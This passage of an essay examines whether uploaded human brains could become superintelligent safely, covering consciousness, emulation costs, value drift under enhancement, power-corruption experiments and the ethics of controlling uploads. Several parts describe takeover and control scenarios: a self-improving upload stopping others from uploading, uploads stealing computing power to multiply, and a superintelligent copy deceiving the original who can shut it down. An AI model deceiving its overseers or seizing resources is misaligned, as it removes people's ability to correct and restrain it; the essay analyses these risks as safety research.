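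Seth's objection works better against real chips than against the thought experiment. A chip could calculate how much waste the neuron would have built up and fire at the right moment, without producing any waste itself. Seth could reply that the chip would also have to exchange the right chemicals with its neighbours, and that engineers who managed all this would have built another living cell. But even if perfect replacement is impossible, that only removes an argument for conscious uploads and does not show that uploads would feel nothing. Seth says only that computational functionalism *may* be wrong. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a commentary on his academic paper, says he is open to consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

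Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google argue that life is itself computational, a view Gardels contrasts with Seth's in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a more demanding functionalism, in which two systems could behave and report identically but differ in what they feel because their internal organisation differs. The simulation may also have to include a body and an environment. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a generic body would be enough or whether an emulation needs the physical and biochemical details of the original body.

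Experts tend to think uploads could be conscious, though less strongly than one survey suggests. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems with experiences are possible in principle. The respondents judged brain simulations the most likely type to have experiences. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who already take the idea seriously. In the 2020 philosophers' survey, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it or leaned against it.

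Chalmers predicts that the doubts will fade once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally. He is probably right that they will fade, but unconscious uploads that behaved normally would be just as convincing, so a society could replace itself with beings that feel nothing and never find out.

### The people who stay biological

If a million people uploaded, more than 99.9% of the world's population would still be biological. Some would be unable to afford uploading, and others would think it meant death. Some might not want to live that long. In the 2020 survey, 41.3% of philosophers said they would not choose immortality. If the scan left the original person unharmed, she too would be left behind, with the same brain as before, while her copy became superintelligent.

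In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) describes an extreme case in which an upload finds a way to make itself smarter, then uses its greater intelligence to improve itself again. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everybody else stayed at roughly human level. It could then stop anyone else from uploading. Bostrom lists this as an existential risk because one selfish upload's preferences might shape the whole future.

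The gap could also open gradually. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which uploads dominate the economy and some biological humans live at its margins on investment income. The essay calls this too optimistic, because very clever uploads should find a way to take that income, and biological humans would then die out unless the uploads supported them. The essay offers little argument that uploads would take the income, but it does show how much the people left behind would depend on the uploads' choices.

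For these people, a mind far more capable than theirs would still control their future. Its human origin may be a reason to expect better treatment than from a non-human AI, but they would be no more able to resist it. Uploading everybody would not necessarily make people equally powerful, because uploads with more computing power could run faster or make more copies of themselves.

### If only uploads remained

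If the last biological humans died and a flourishing civilisation of uploads carried on, whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on whose extinction or lost potential counts. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than one species, because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. He thinks that it might be very good for humans to change themselves into something other than *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently preventing such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

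His estimates of what is at stake include uploads. If only biological humans count, his lower bound for the future is 10³⁴ years of human life. If most future minds run on computers, it is 10⁵⁴ years of experience by emulated human brains, a hundred billion billion times as much.

On this definition, the end of biological humans need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the uploads' lives are worth having. Bostrom says it would be a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replaced biological intelligence, however rich and capable the machines were. Someone who shares Seth's view of consciousness could therefore accept Bostrom's definition and still regard a world of uploads as a catastrophe. A future full of conscious minds that were much less happy than they could have been might also count as one.

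Greaves (2023) argues similarly in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, from an impartial point of view, replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if the successors are also intelligent and sentient. Greaves adds that even a takeover by AI that feels nothing need not be a catastrophe if that AI then creates many other beings with good lives.

Greaves contrasts this with a partial point of view based on special concern for humans. Many people have that concern and could reject the upload future even if it contained far more happiness. They could also define existential risk differently. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts Bostrom's wording about Earth-originating life with a definition that focuses on *Homo sapiens*. Under that definition, the disappearance of biological humans looks like the outcome to prevent.

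People who care mainly about those alive today have a different objection. In 2002 Bostrom left open whether a desirable future should contain as many as possible of the people now alive. If it should, even a smooth transition that came after nearly all of them had died would be an existential catastrophe. Uploading everyone now alive would satisfy this requirement on the psychological view, but not on the biological one.

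The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, values humanity's future as a shared project that includes its sciences, its cultural traditions and the lives of its children and grandchildren. Uploads who remembered growing up in those traditions could plausibly continue the project, but it is less clear that they would be continuing it if they had displaced the last biological families.

None of these definitions settles whether replacement would be acceptable. If uploads killed eight billion people and then built a splendid civilisation, the killing would be one of the worst crimes imaginable, even though the potential of Earth-originating life survived. A peaceful decline over several centuries, in which people freely chose to upload or to have no children, would be very different. Bostrom's definition is meant for thinking about the whole long-term future, and it does not fully capture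 what most people fear from AI, which includes their own and their families' deaths.

### What the argument for safety needs

An upload can share its original's goals for the wider world without being the same person as her. If she wants to prevent pandemics, a faithful copy will too, even if the biological view is correct and she died during the procedure. The copy does not have to be conscious either, as long as it behaves as she would have. So someone who wants uploads only to restrain dangerous AI for people who remain biological can leave both questions open, although the uploads' own welfare would still matter if they can feel.

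Being the same person does not guarantee alignment, either. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of how their mind works, as long as it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before. On this view, someone may therefore count as the same person even after their values have changed in ways that would once have appalled them.

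If a woman uploads to save herself from an AI catastrophe, whether she succeeds depends almost entirely on identity and consciousness. If the copy is somebody else, she has left behind someone capable who supports her causes, but she hasn't saved herself. For her neighbour who hasn't uploaded, safety depends on whether the copy still wants him to live and be free once it is far more powerful than he is, and whether it can protect him from everything else that is more powerful than him. This is true whether or not the copy is really her.

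## Could an upload become superintelligent without its values changing?

An upload will not be superintelligent at first. A copy of a physicist will be only as intelligent as the physicist, and Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that, past a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent minds. To take an upload beyond human level, its operators would have to run it faster, run many copies of it, or alter it. Running it faster or copying it leaves the mind's design unchanged, so these methods put its values at less risk than altering it would, but they may not be enough to make it superintelligent.

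### Running faster

Earlier writing about uploads often assumed very high speeds. Hanson's *The Age of Em* calls an upload that runs at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em", and assumes that hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the ceiling much lower, at about five times human speed. It estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor that AI companies use to train and run their models. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour, an upload would cost about $40,000 an hour.

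The number of chips an upload needs depends mainly on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and the computer has to store the current state of each one and, if the upload is to learn, how it is changing. After some compression this comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the upload needs about 40,000 of them. The lower estimates assume that engineers could delete many of the weakest connections without harm, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain simulation. The arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000 chips, because most neurons in the cortex fire just a few times a second and the software doesn't have to update a connection until a signal reaches it.

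The time step limits how fast the upload can run. A neuron's electrical state changes so fast that the software has to recalculate it every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next. The faster the upload runs, the less real time there is for each step. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic.

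| Speed | Real time per step | What that allows |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | Ample time |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | The arithmetic, plus 9 microseconds for communication |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | Not quite the arithmetic |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | About one message across the network and back |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | Light travels 30 metres |

These figures are rough. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices behind them, and nobody has run anything comparable at full speed. The largest simulation the memo mentions, from 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors at about 1/120 of real time.

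Better hardware would help. Chips with more memory would make an upload cheaper, and spreading the neurons over more chips would shorten the arithmetic but cost more. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so with a good layout, distant chips might not need to exchange messages at every step. A purpose-built machine could therefore run faster than five times real time, perhaps much faster, but reaching a thousand times real time would probably require a machine much more compact than a data centre.

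The brain may also need less arithmetic than the memo assumes. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* cites estimates of around 10¹⁵ operations a second, which one high-end graphics processor could perform in 2023. The memo's range is several hundred to a thousand times higher. If the low estimates are right, uploads could run faster, but they might not need many fewer chips, because the state of the connections still has to be stored.

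Engineers might get round the memory problem by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the upload and running that network instead. The memo suggests, as a guess, that this could work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but expresses much less confidence about how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To get training data on that development, engineers might have to run the upload through years of experience, which would be a serious thing to do to a person.

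Distillation also loses much of uploading's appeal, because the smaller network would be a trained system, and its developers would have to find out whether it had learned the woman's values or only something that looked like them during training. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth hopes a learning system could eventually become a faithful emulation by imitating a person closely enough, but he suspects imitation by very large networks is not safe by default.

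If engineers do reach five times human speed, the physicist's upload would do five years of work each calendar year and might accomplish a great deal. Its values would be less likely to change than at the extreme speeds that isolate an upload from other people, since a friend's ten-second reply would feel like only fifty seconds. But Chalmers reserves the word "superintelligence" for a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he does not count speed alone as intelligence. Even five hundred extra years would not take an ordinary physicist that far if some ideas are beyond him.

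### Running many copies

The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI hardware equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If 1% of that went to uploads, it could run about 20 of them. At five times human speed, they would do 100 person-years of work in a year, for about $7 billion in running costs. The memo finds that each hour an upload experiences would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior human worker's time at $200. The 20,000 chips needed to run one upload could instead run more than 1,000 copies of a leading AI model.

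Cheaper hardware would make larger teams possible, and a team can do things that none of its members could do alone. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, for example. Copies of one person would have some advantages over an ordinary team. They would start with the same knowledge and trust one another, and each could then spend years on a different speciality. But they would also start with the same blind spots and resentments. If the original cannot see why a proof fails, her first twenty copies probably can't either, and if she holds a grudge, they will start out holding it too.

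A copy starts with the original's values. Chalmers expects uploads to keep their originals' basic values, while their less basic values may change with their circumstances. A person who cares about her own survival may, as an upload, come to care more about uploads in general than about biological people. Chalmers expects such differences to grow if designers make several copies of one person. A copy that spends five years negotiating with governments will end up somewhat different from one that spends them on mathematics.

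Running uploads faster and copying them could create an exceptionally productive research institute whose members still had recognisably human values. That might be enough for the more modest hope that uploads could help make other AI safe. But the forum claim depends on the humans themselves becoming superintelligent, which would probably require changing how their minds work.

### Why a brain is hard to improve

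Making an upload does not require understanding how it works. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares uploading to writing an emulator, a program that lets a new computer run software made for an old one. The programmer has to reproduce the old machine's behavior but doesn't need to understand how the old software works. This makes uploads easier to build but harder to improve, because their makers could have a working mind without knowing which part of it to change.

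Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the main difficulty in 2009. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so if engineers enlarge one, the others receive signals outside the range they evolved to handle. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are often unusually sociable and lack an ordinary fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that some of their symptoms arise because their frontal cortex is too large relative to the rest of the brain and its signals dominate. His explanation is disputable, but if he is right, changing the size of one region can change how a person feels about other people.

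Even a small improvement could be awkward to install. Suppose an upload wants its computer to multiply numbers directly, without simulating the neurons that multiplication normally involves. Engineers would have to recognise from its neural activity that it wanted to multiply, work out which numbers it had in mind, and turn the answer into activity that the rest of the brain could use, all of which would be much harder than giving it a calculator.

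Brains can survive a good deal of damage, which is one reason to be more optimistic. Another is that evolution worked under limits that don't apply to an upload. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a bigger brain needs more food. Some simple changes might therefore bring real gains that evolution could not make. One reply to Yudkowsky suggested adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion, then searching for better relative sizes for each region.

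A more hopeful idea is that engineers could lock an upload's values in place and improve everything else. Hanson responded to a version of this in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a 2016 mailing list exchange. His correspondent thought that because the brain is highly modular, an upload could protect its most important memories and attitudes and clear out the clutter around them. Hanson saw no sign that the brain was more modular than most software, and thought the idea that it would be vastly easier to modify sounded like "wishful thinking". The drug experiments support him, since an engineer who adjusted serotonin to improve an upload's learning could also change its conscience.

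### Selecting for intelligence

In 2016 Alex Mennen argued that operators could probably make an upload more intelligent without understanding its brain. They would make many copies, change each one slightly at random, give them all the same difficult problems, and repeat the process with copies of the best performer. Most random changes do harm, so this would create many psychologically broken people. But a few copies would be a little cleverer, and their descendants might be cleverer still. If uploads did this to themselves, each generation could also get better at running the process, and Mennen thought an intelligence explosion would probably follow.

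The operators would be scoring only intelligence, and nothing in the procedure would stop the rest of the mind from changing. One copy might be selected because it has stopped caring about its friends and concentrates better. Another might be selected for its improved memory and pass on a weakened sense of guilt that didn't affect its score. The operators might not notice either change. An intelligence test would not have revealed the change in moral judgement that Koenigs and colleagues found in patients with prefrontal injuries.

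Suppose each round of enhancement preserves 98% of what matters in the upload's values. After fifty rounds, about 36% would be left (0.98⁵⁰). To keep 95% after fifty rounds, each round would have to preserve about 99.9%.

The 98% is invented, and nobody can measure values on a scale like this. The calculation also assumes that every loss adds to the ones before it. If each round moved the upload's values a small distance in a random direction, the total distance would grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, and fifty steps of 2% would come to about 14%. But selection is unlikely to move values in random directions. If single-minded copies do better on the tests, they will do so in every round, and the upload's values will move further in the same direction each time.

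Suppose, with the same invented figure, that the operators can detect a change of 5% or more. They will never notice a change if they compare each winner only with the previous one, but they will notice one by the third round if they compare each winner with the original upload.

Mennen suggested that operators leave long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation had time to work out how to limit further drift. He also suggested stopping after modest gains and asking the slightly cleverer uploads to work on designing safe AI from scratch. Eventually a modified upload might understand itself well enough to improve without much more drift, perhaps before its values had changed much. But an upload that learned to protect its values would protect the ones it had by then. In the illustration, ten rounds would leave about 82% of what mattered, and the upload might not think the rest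 was worth restoring.

These precautions depend on who runs the process, and Mennen thought the people who volunteer might not be cautious. Early uploading will probably be dangerous, so it will attract people who tolerate risk. Anyone willing to run the selection process on themselves must also be willing to create many damaged copies of their own mind. The precautions also work only if everyone who can modify uploads adopts them, so Mennen preferred strict regulation or a monopoly to making the technology widely available.

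Selection would also be slow and, at the memo's prices, expensive. At five times human speed, watching one altered upload for a year of its own time would take about ten weeks and cost $70 million. Fifty rounds of a hundred copies each would take ten years and cost $350 billion. If the operators watched each copy for only a week of its own time, the project would take about ten weeks and cost $7 billion, so they would be under pressure to use short tests. A week may be long enough to find out whether a copy solves harder problems, but not to find out how it changes after betraying a friend or being proved wrong.

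Mennen still thought that developing uploads first would probably be safer than building AI from scratch. An upload starts with human values and may lose only some of them, so the result could be much worse than people hoped and still much better than extinction. Mennen also saw a slightly greater chance of something worse than extinction with uploads, because human brains already have a capacity for malice. This is a reasonable argument that uploads might lower the risk, but Mennen accepts that they would not eliminate it.

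### Slower and safer ways to grow

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that complex brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an upload beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is right that large gains are hard to find, Mennen's fifty successful rounds may never happen. The upload's values would then be in much less danger, but it wouldn't become superintelligent either. The forum claim requires changes large enough to transform a mind's abilities without changing its values, and Hanson's view gives no reason to think such changes are possible.

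His assumption may not last in any case. Hanson also expected non-human AI to be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. If AI is more capable than that, it might help neuroscientists understand brains much better than he supposed, and then engineers would not have to make their changes blindly.

Wyeth proposes that an upload should become more capable by writing its own software tools, roughly meaning programs that work for reasons the upload understands, rather than huge trained systems full of rules of thumb that nobody chose. An upload with an excellent theorem prover and a good simulator could do far more than the original person, and its values would have no special reason to change, any more than an accountant's do when she gets a spreadsheet. This is probably the safest way for an upload to increase its abilities.

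It may also be too slow. Wyeth thinks human brains are inefficient and that tools alone would probably not make up for this. He expects the upload would also have to become more rational, and how to do that without losing its values is still a research problem. He thinks the problem would be less urgent if people could pause more dangerous kinds of AI research, because uploads could work on it first at perhaps a hundred times the present pace. On the memo's figures, no single upload could think that fast. Twenty uploads at five times human speed could do a hundred years of work in one year, but each would have only five years of thinking time in that year to follow any one train of thought.

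Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who opposes research on brain emulation because of its effect on other AI, is more willing than Wyeth to let a finished upload change itself. Benson-Tilsen calls self-modification "pretty risky" because an upload might damage its values by accident, or keep them and become corrupted by its new power. But Benson-Tilsen thinks it could probably be done well with safeguards, and may be worth the risk because the alternative is likely to be extinction by other AI. Somebody who expects non-human AI to be fairly safe has much less reason to take that risk. Even if Benson-Tilsen is right, self-modification would still be dangerous.

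An emergency would make caution harder. Chalmers points out that a mind which wants its successors to share its values may want other things more. If it could save the world only by creating a powerful successor immediately, it might not have time to get the successor's values right. Uploads built to deal with dangerous AI could easily face this choice.

Some changes would be welcome. If the upload learns that a charity she supports does more harm than good, she will stop giving to it, and her original would want her to. Some philosophers, following Kant, think that more rational minds tend to have better values, so a superintelligent upload might be a better person than her original. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a mind can be perfectly rational and still want almost anything. If Hume is right, becoming more intelligent will not correct values that got worse during the process.

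### Checking an altered brain

The 2026 memo questions whether an altered upload would be easier to trust than a trained network. Developers choose a network's architecture and can see far more of what happens inside it than neuroscientists can in a brain. By the time uploads exist, developers will also have spent much more effort on testing and aligning networks. Making somebody far more intelligent is a much bigger intervention than giving them a drug. Developers can release the exact version of a network they tested, but an upload that has to learn will have changed within a week of testing.

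This is only a comparison, since developers cannot fully predict or control trained networks either. 80,000 Hours counts people's long experience with human minds in favour of emulations, and that experience would help at first. An experienced psychiatrist might learn a lot from talking to a new upload. But after fifty alterations, the upload would be a kind of mind that nobody had met before, and a reassuring manner might no longer mean what it does in an ordinary person.

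One advantage of uploads is that they start from a person whom others may already have reason to trust. Operators could save a copy before each alteration, give the old and new versions the same hard choices, and restore the old one if they disliked the results. A trained network usually has no earlier version that anybody trusted with power.

The unaltered upload could judge whether her altered copy's values had changed. She knows her own mind better than any outside examiner does, and she has a strong interest in what becomes of it. For another $40,000 an hour, operators could keep her running beside the copy and give her the authority to shut it down. She would judge best while the copy was only slightly more intelligent than she was. A superintelligent copy would remember being her, so it would know exactly what she hoped to hear and could use that to deceive her.

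## Would a superintelligent human be safe for everyone else?

If an upload became superintelligent and kept all the values of the person it was copied from, it would want what that person wants and pose little danger to them. It may still be a serious danger to other people, because people want different things, and some want things at others' expense.

*3. Uploading*, a forum post in a series on AI and ethics, argues that someone with human values is not necessarily aligned with humans. Stalin had human values, but they did little to help the citizens of Russia. People need locks and police because human desires don't make them safe for one another. Wanting what another person wants, for that person's sake, is unusual enough to have its own name, love, and even good parents do it with some self-interest. No human meets the post's standard for a perfectly aligned AI, which would have no selfish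 desires and would want to survive only so that it could go on helping.

That is a very high standard, and people who fall well short of it still make good neighbours. Most have a conscience and some sense of fairness, they live among people about as strong as they are, and courts deal with the exceptions. But no court could restrain a superintelligent upload that had no equal, so everyone else would have to rely on its conscience alone.

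A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* described some people whose consciences would not be enough to keep others safe. One was a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else. Others were the commenter's own distant ancestors, who were already free to worship as they chose but left to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. The commenter would regard a perfectly faithful superintelligent copy of any of them as an existential risk, and thought copies of the ancestors might be worse than extinction because someone would recreate Hell and start sending people there.

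Zealots are a harder problem for advocates of uploading. Better screening might catch an amoral executive, but it could miss a zealot who is honest, brave and kind to friends, and who sincerely believes that controlling everybody is for their own good.

*3. Uploading* gives reasons to doubt that unlimited virtual palaces would persuade a tyrant to leave everyone else alone. Dictators also want obedience, admiration and favours for their relatives, and they rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies. An upload with no rivals could retire safely, but it might still want to be obeyed.

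### Moral mistakes on a large scale

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, raised a different worry in the same discussion. People with the resources of whole stars or galaxies might do terrible things with them, or waste them on a future far worse than it could have been. Even well-meaning people could do either. If a respectable landowner of 1750 had become superintelligent, he might have made the social order of his time permanent and believed he had done everyone a service. People today may be making equally serious mistakes.

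Wyeth replied that good government could prevent the terrible outcomes, though he admitted that the record so far is poor, since countries with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. Surveillance might be easier in a society of uploads, but the possible suffering would be far greater. Waste troubled him less because he was "trying not to die here", and he wrote that he could accept losing 10% or 20% of what the future might hold.

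Anyone facing extinction within a few years could reasonably feel the same. But a permanent and drastic loss of potential is also an existential catastrophe, and Dai worries about losses that could be much larger than 20%. Dai would prefer to pause AI for decades, until people understand much better how to answer philosophical questions. Dai thinks uploading carefully chosen people might be acceptable but "a lot scarier", partly because power corrupts.

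### Does power change how people behave?

Historical dictators are poor evidence that power corrupts, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by appointing leaders at random and letting them divide real money.

In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school became leaders. Each made one anonymous decision about payments to themselves and to followers in the same room. In the simplest version, a leader had one follower and three options. The default paid the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers. Some had a fourth option, which gave the leader an extra 150 points and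 cost the followers a combined 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that increased their own payment but reduced the group's total.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Participants first said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 97% picked the default or the generous option, and the experimenters told everyone the result. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the lucrative fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option at the start, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

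A personality test for honesty predicted how selfishly leaders behaved at the start, but not how strongly power changed them. Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, though it also increased selfish choices among those with less.

Leaders in these experiments may have taken more mainly because there was more to take. The fourth option was much more tempting, and because the experimenters held the total loss constant, three followers each lost only a third as much as a single follower would have. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a newly powerful leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). It then rose to 39% with the extra option. This explanation would offer little reassurance to people living under a superintelligence, which could take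 almost anything.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same method in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), with 445 students, 177 of them leaders. The extra option again led to more self-interested choices. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, but the evidence that this made them act more selfishly was only suggestive.

Other research on power should be treated more cautiously, because many experiments only ask people to remember or imagine being powerful, which can reveal what the experimenter hopes to find. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested this online with 1,632 people. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but had no significant effect when their choices had real consequences. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real power over real money, so their results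 are less open to this criticism.

The experiments only had students dividing modest sums in a laboratory. Somebody who takes a few francs from a stranger may be horrified at the thought of letting that stranger die, and even among the most powerful leaders, about a fifth declined to profit at the group's expense. But the leaders were anonymous and nobody could punish them, which is roughly the position of a superintelligence without rivals. We cannot predict from these experiments what an upload would do with the world, but they are a good reason not to rely on what a candidate says beforehand about how a responsible leader behaves.

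### Stolen computers and private servers

People might also do dangerous things to get uploads or the computers that run them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

Uploads need computing power to run. If owners can protect their computers, a government or company that wants more uploads has to buy or build more hardware, and rivals can estimate its strength. If processing time is easy to steal, a small group of uploads could break into data centres and multiply before anyone noticed. A government that feared this might attack first. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore considered uploading comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing power, and more likely to destabilise international politics if they can't.

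Eckersley and Sandberg also thought uploads would be safer if they came sooner, while computers were slower, because their effects would then be more gradual. Based on the figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the first uploads would need about 20,000 AI chips each, and a theft on that scale would be hard to hide. If engineers could later run an upload on a single chip, stealing enough hardware for an army of uploads would be much easier. With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, since there would then be more uploads at the start.

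Whether developers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. If the machines that run uploads are secure, publishing lets many groups make uploads and keeps any one of them from getting far ahead. But if the machines are insecure, attackers could steal brain scans and the computing power to run them, and publishing would give them working software. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness because they saw some reasons to expect that the machines could be secure.

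However, engineers may not build the most secure systems they can. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley explained that computers could keep data encrypted at every stage, but that nobody built them that way because they were less convenient to work with. Cloud servers decrypted data to process it. Anyone who broke into such a server could steal a copy of a person uploaded to it.

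Encryption that kept thieves away from an upload could also hide it from anyone trying to rescue it. Another commenter on Wyeth's post feared that people would fill private servers with uploads and do whatever they liked to them, undetected. The commenter argued that democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up if necessary, but that captive uploads could not, so governments would gradually stop defending them.

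Wyeth doubted that anyone can predict a society of uploads in such detail, and expected a huge amount of planning once uploading looked practical. He may be right about the planning, but a captor would need only one copied file and enough hardware. Enforcing a ban would therefore mean inspecting private computers, which many people would resist for good reasons. At $40,000 an hour, though, few people could afford to hold an upload captive at first.

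### Would controlling uploads wrong them?

A cautious society might restrict what uploads can do. *3. Uploading* suggests banning most copying and self-improvement, or allowing them only for uploads that accept conditions such as less mental privacy, changes that make them more aligned, or supervision by an aligned superintelligence. It also proposes "One Upload, One Vote", a rule that gives a person and all their copies a single shared vote, so nobody can win an election by duplicating themselves. The rule is fair and simple, but it restrains a superintelligence only if somebody else can enforce the election result.

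In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that making a digital mind safe could involve treating a person terribly. They imagine Emma, a brain emulation that a company builds in 2080 by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind comes to work much like an ordinary person's, though she is not an upload of any one volunteer. The company lets her believe that she has escaped into the real world, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. It also puts her through bereavement to see whether grief makes her dangerous. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.

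Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, monitors her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify its treatment of Emma by saying that her life is good overall. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. The finished Emma's pleasure also does nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted. The company might also argue that an untested Emma could destroy humanity. Bradley and Saad accept that anyone who creates such a mind has strong reason to align it, but they are wary of the argument because people have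 often excused atrocities against outsiders as necessary for the greater good. If the company claims that less scrupulous rivals will otherwise get there first, it also helps to create the race it fears. Bradley and Saad think that doubts about Emma's consciousness wouldn't excuse the company either, because even a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's would make this treatment hard to justify, given how many copies there are and how long they live.

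The argument is weaker against uploading a willing adult. Emma could not consent to the process that created her, but before the scan a volunteer could agree to confinement, monitoring and even some deceptive tests. A faithful copy would also begin with a working mind, so the company would not need millions of simulated years to produce one.

Consent would not solve everything. People in a medical trial can normally withdraw, but an upload that asks to leave safety testing may be the one its operators are most afraid to release. It is also unclear whether a person can consent on behalf of her copies. Harsh treatment could make uploads more dangerous, since an upload that discovered it had lived through a hundred staged escapes would have good reason to distrust its makers.

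One commenter on *3. Uploading* would still edit and control an upload if humanity's survival depended on it, but admitted that this was "pretty dystopian". Many people would probably agree if the alternative were extinction. However, if a plan depends on enslaving uploads, we can hardly argue that it is safe on the grounds that uploads are people like us.

### Many uploads, carefully chosen

Wyeth proposes guarding against bad uploads by uploading many people, more than ten once the technology is well tested and eventually perhaps everyone. If some uploads turn out to be evil, the others will have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

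Whether uploading many people is safer than uploading one depends on whether a single upload can overpower the rest. Suppose one person in a hundred would be a tyrant if given the chance. If operators upload one person at random, there is a 1% chance that a tyrant has all the power. If they upload a hundred, the chance that at least one is a tyrant is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That does little harm if the other uploads can restrain any tyrants among them, but if whoever improves fastest can defeat everyone else, uploading more people gives more tyrants a chance to win.

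*3. Uploading* predicts that whoever upgrades fastest will win. In its example, a person who upgraded to an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against someone with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. These numbers are figurative, since IQ tests can't measure such scores, but the concern is reasonable. The post argues that minds whose abilities differ by more than a factor of two or three have no practical way to live together fairly unless an aligned superintelligence smarter than all of them enforces the law. Building one would require solving alignment, the problem that uploading was supposed to avoid. Uploads might instead improve together in small steps and share computing power equally, though competition between them would make any such agreement harder to keep.

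Operators could also choose the first uploads carefully. This should help, because people differ a lot and some have spent decades showing how they treat those who depend on them. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by DeCelles and others in which power was more likely to make people self-interested if being moral mattered little to their identity. In their own study, however, the honesty test did not identify the leaders who would resist power. Operators would probably learn more by repeatedly giving candidates real authority than by using a questionnaire, but nobody can give a candidate the authority of a superintelligence as a trial.

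Someone would also have to choose whom to upload first. Wyeth suggested selecting the first few batches for philosophical competence. Dai objected that such people are much more likely than average to be atheists, so many others would oppose giving them so much power. Dai also asked why the first uploads would go on to upload everyone else. Wyeth said he would not try to become a singleton and would probably upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch, meaning people from roughly the community in which the two were arguing. People outside that community might not find this answer reassuring.

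The most hopeful reply is that most people wish others at least some good, which might be enough. In the electric shock experiment by Crockett and colleagues, volunteers on placebo gave up more money to spare an anonymous stranger than to spare themselves. A superintelligent upload could be generous while sacrificing far less. If it controlled a solar system's resources, it could keep eight billion people safe and comfortable with a tiny fraction of them. Bendahan's leaders had to give up money they could have kept, so their selfishness does not show that they would refuse to help when helping required almost no sacrifice.

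This is a good reason to expect that an ordinary person, chosen at random and made superintelligent, would not let everyone die. But generosity that requires little sacrifice protects people only from an upload that is selfish or indifferent, not from a zealot who interferes with people's lives on principle or a sadist who wants them to suffer.

### An upload or a non-human AI?

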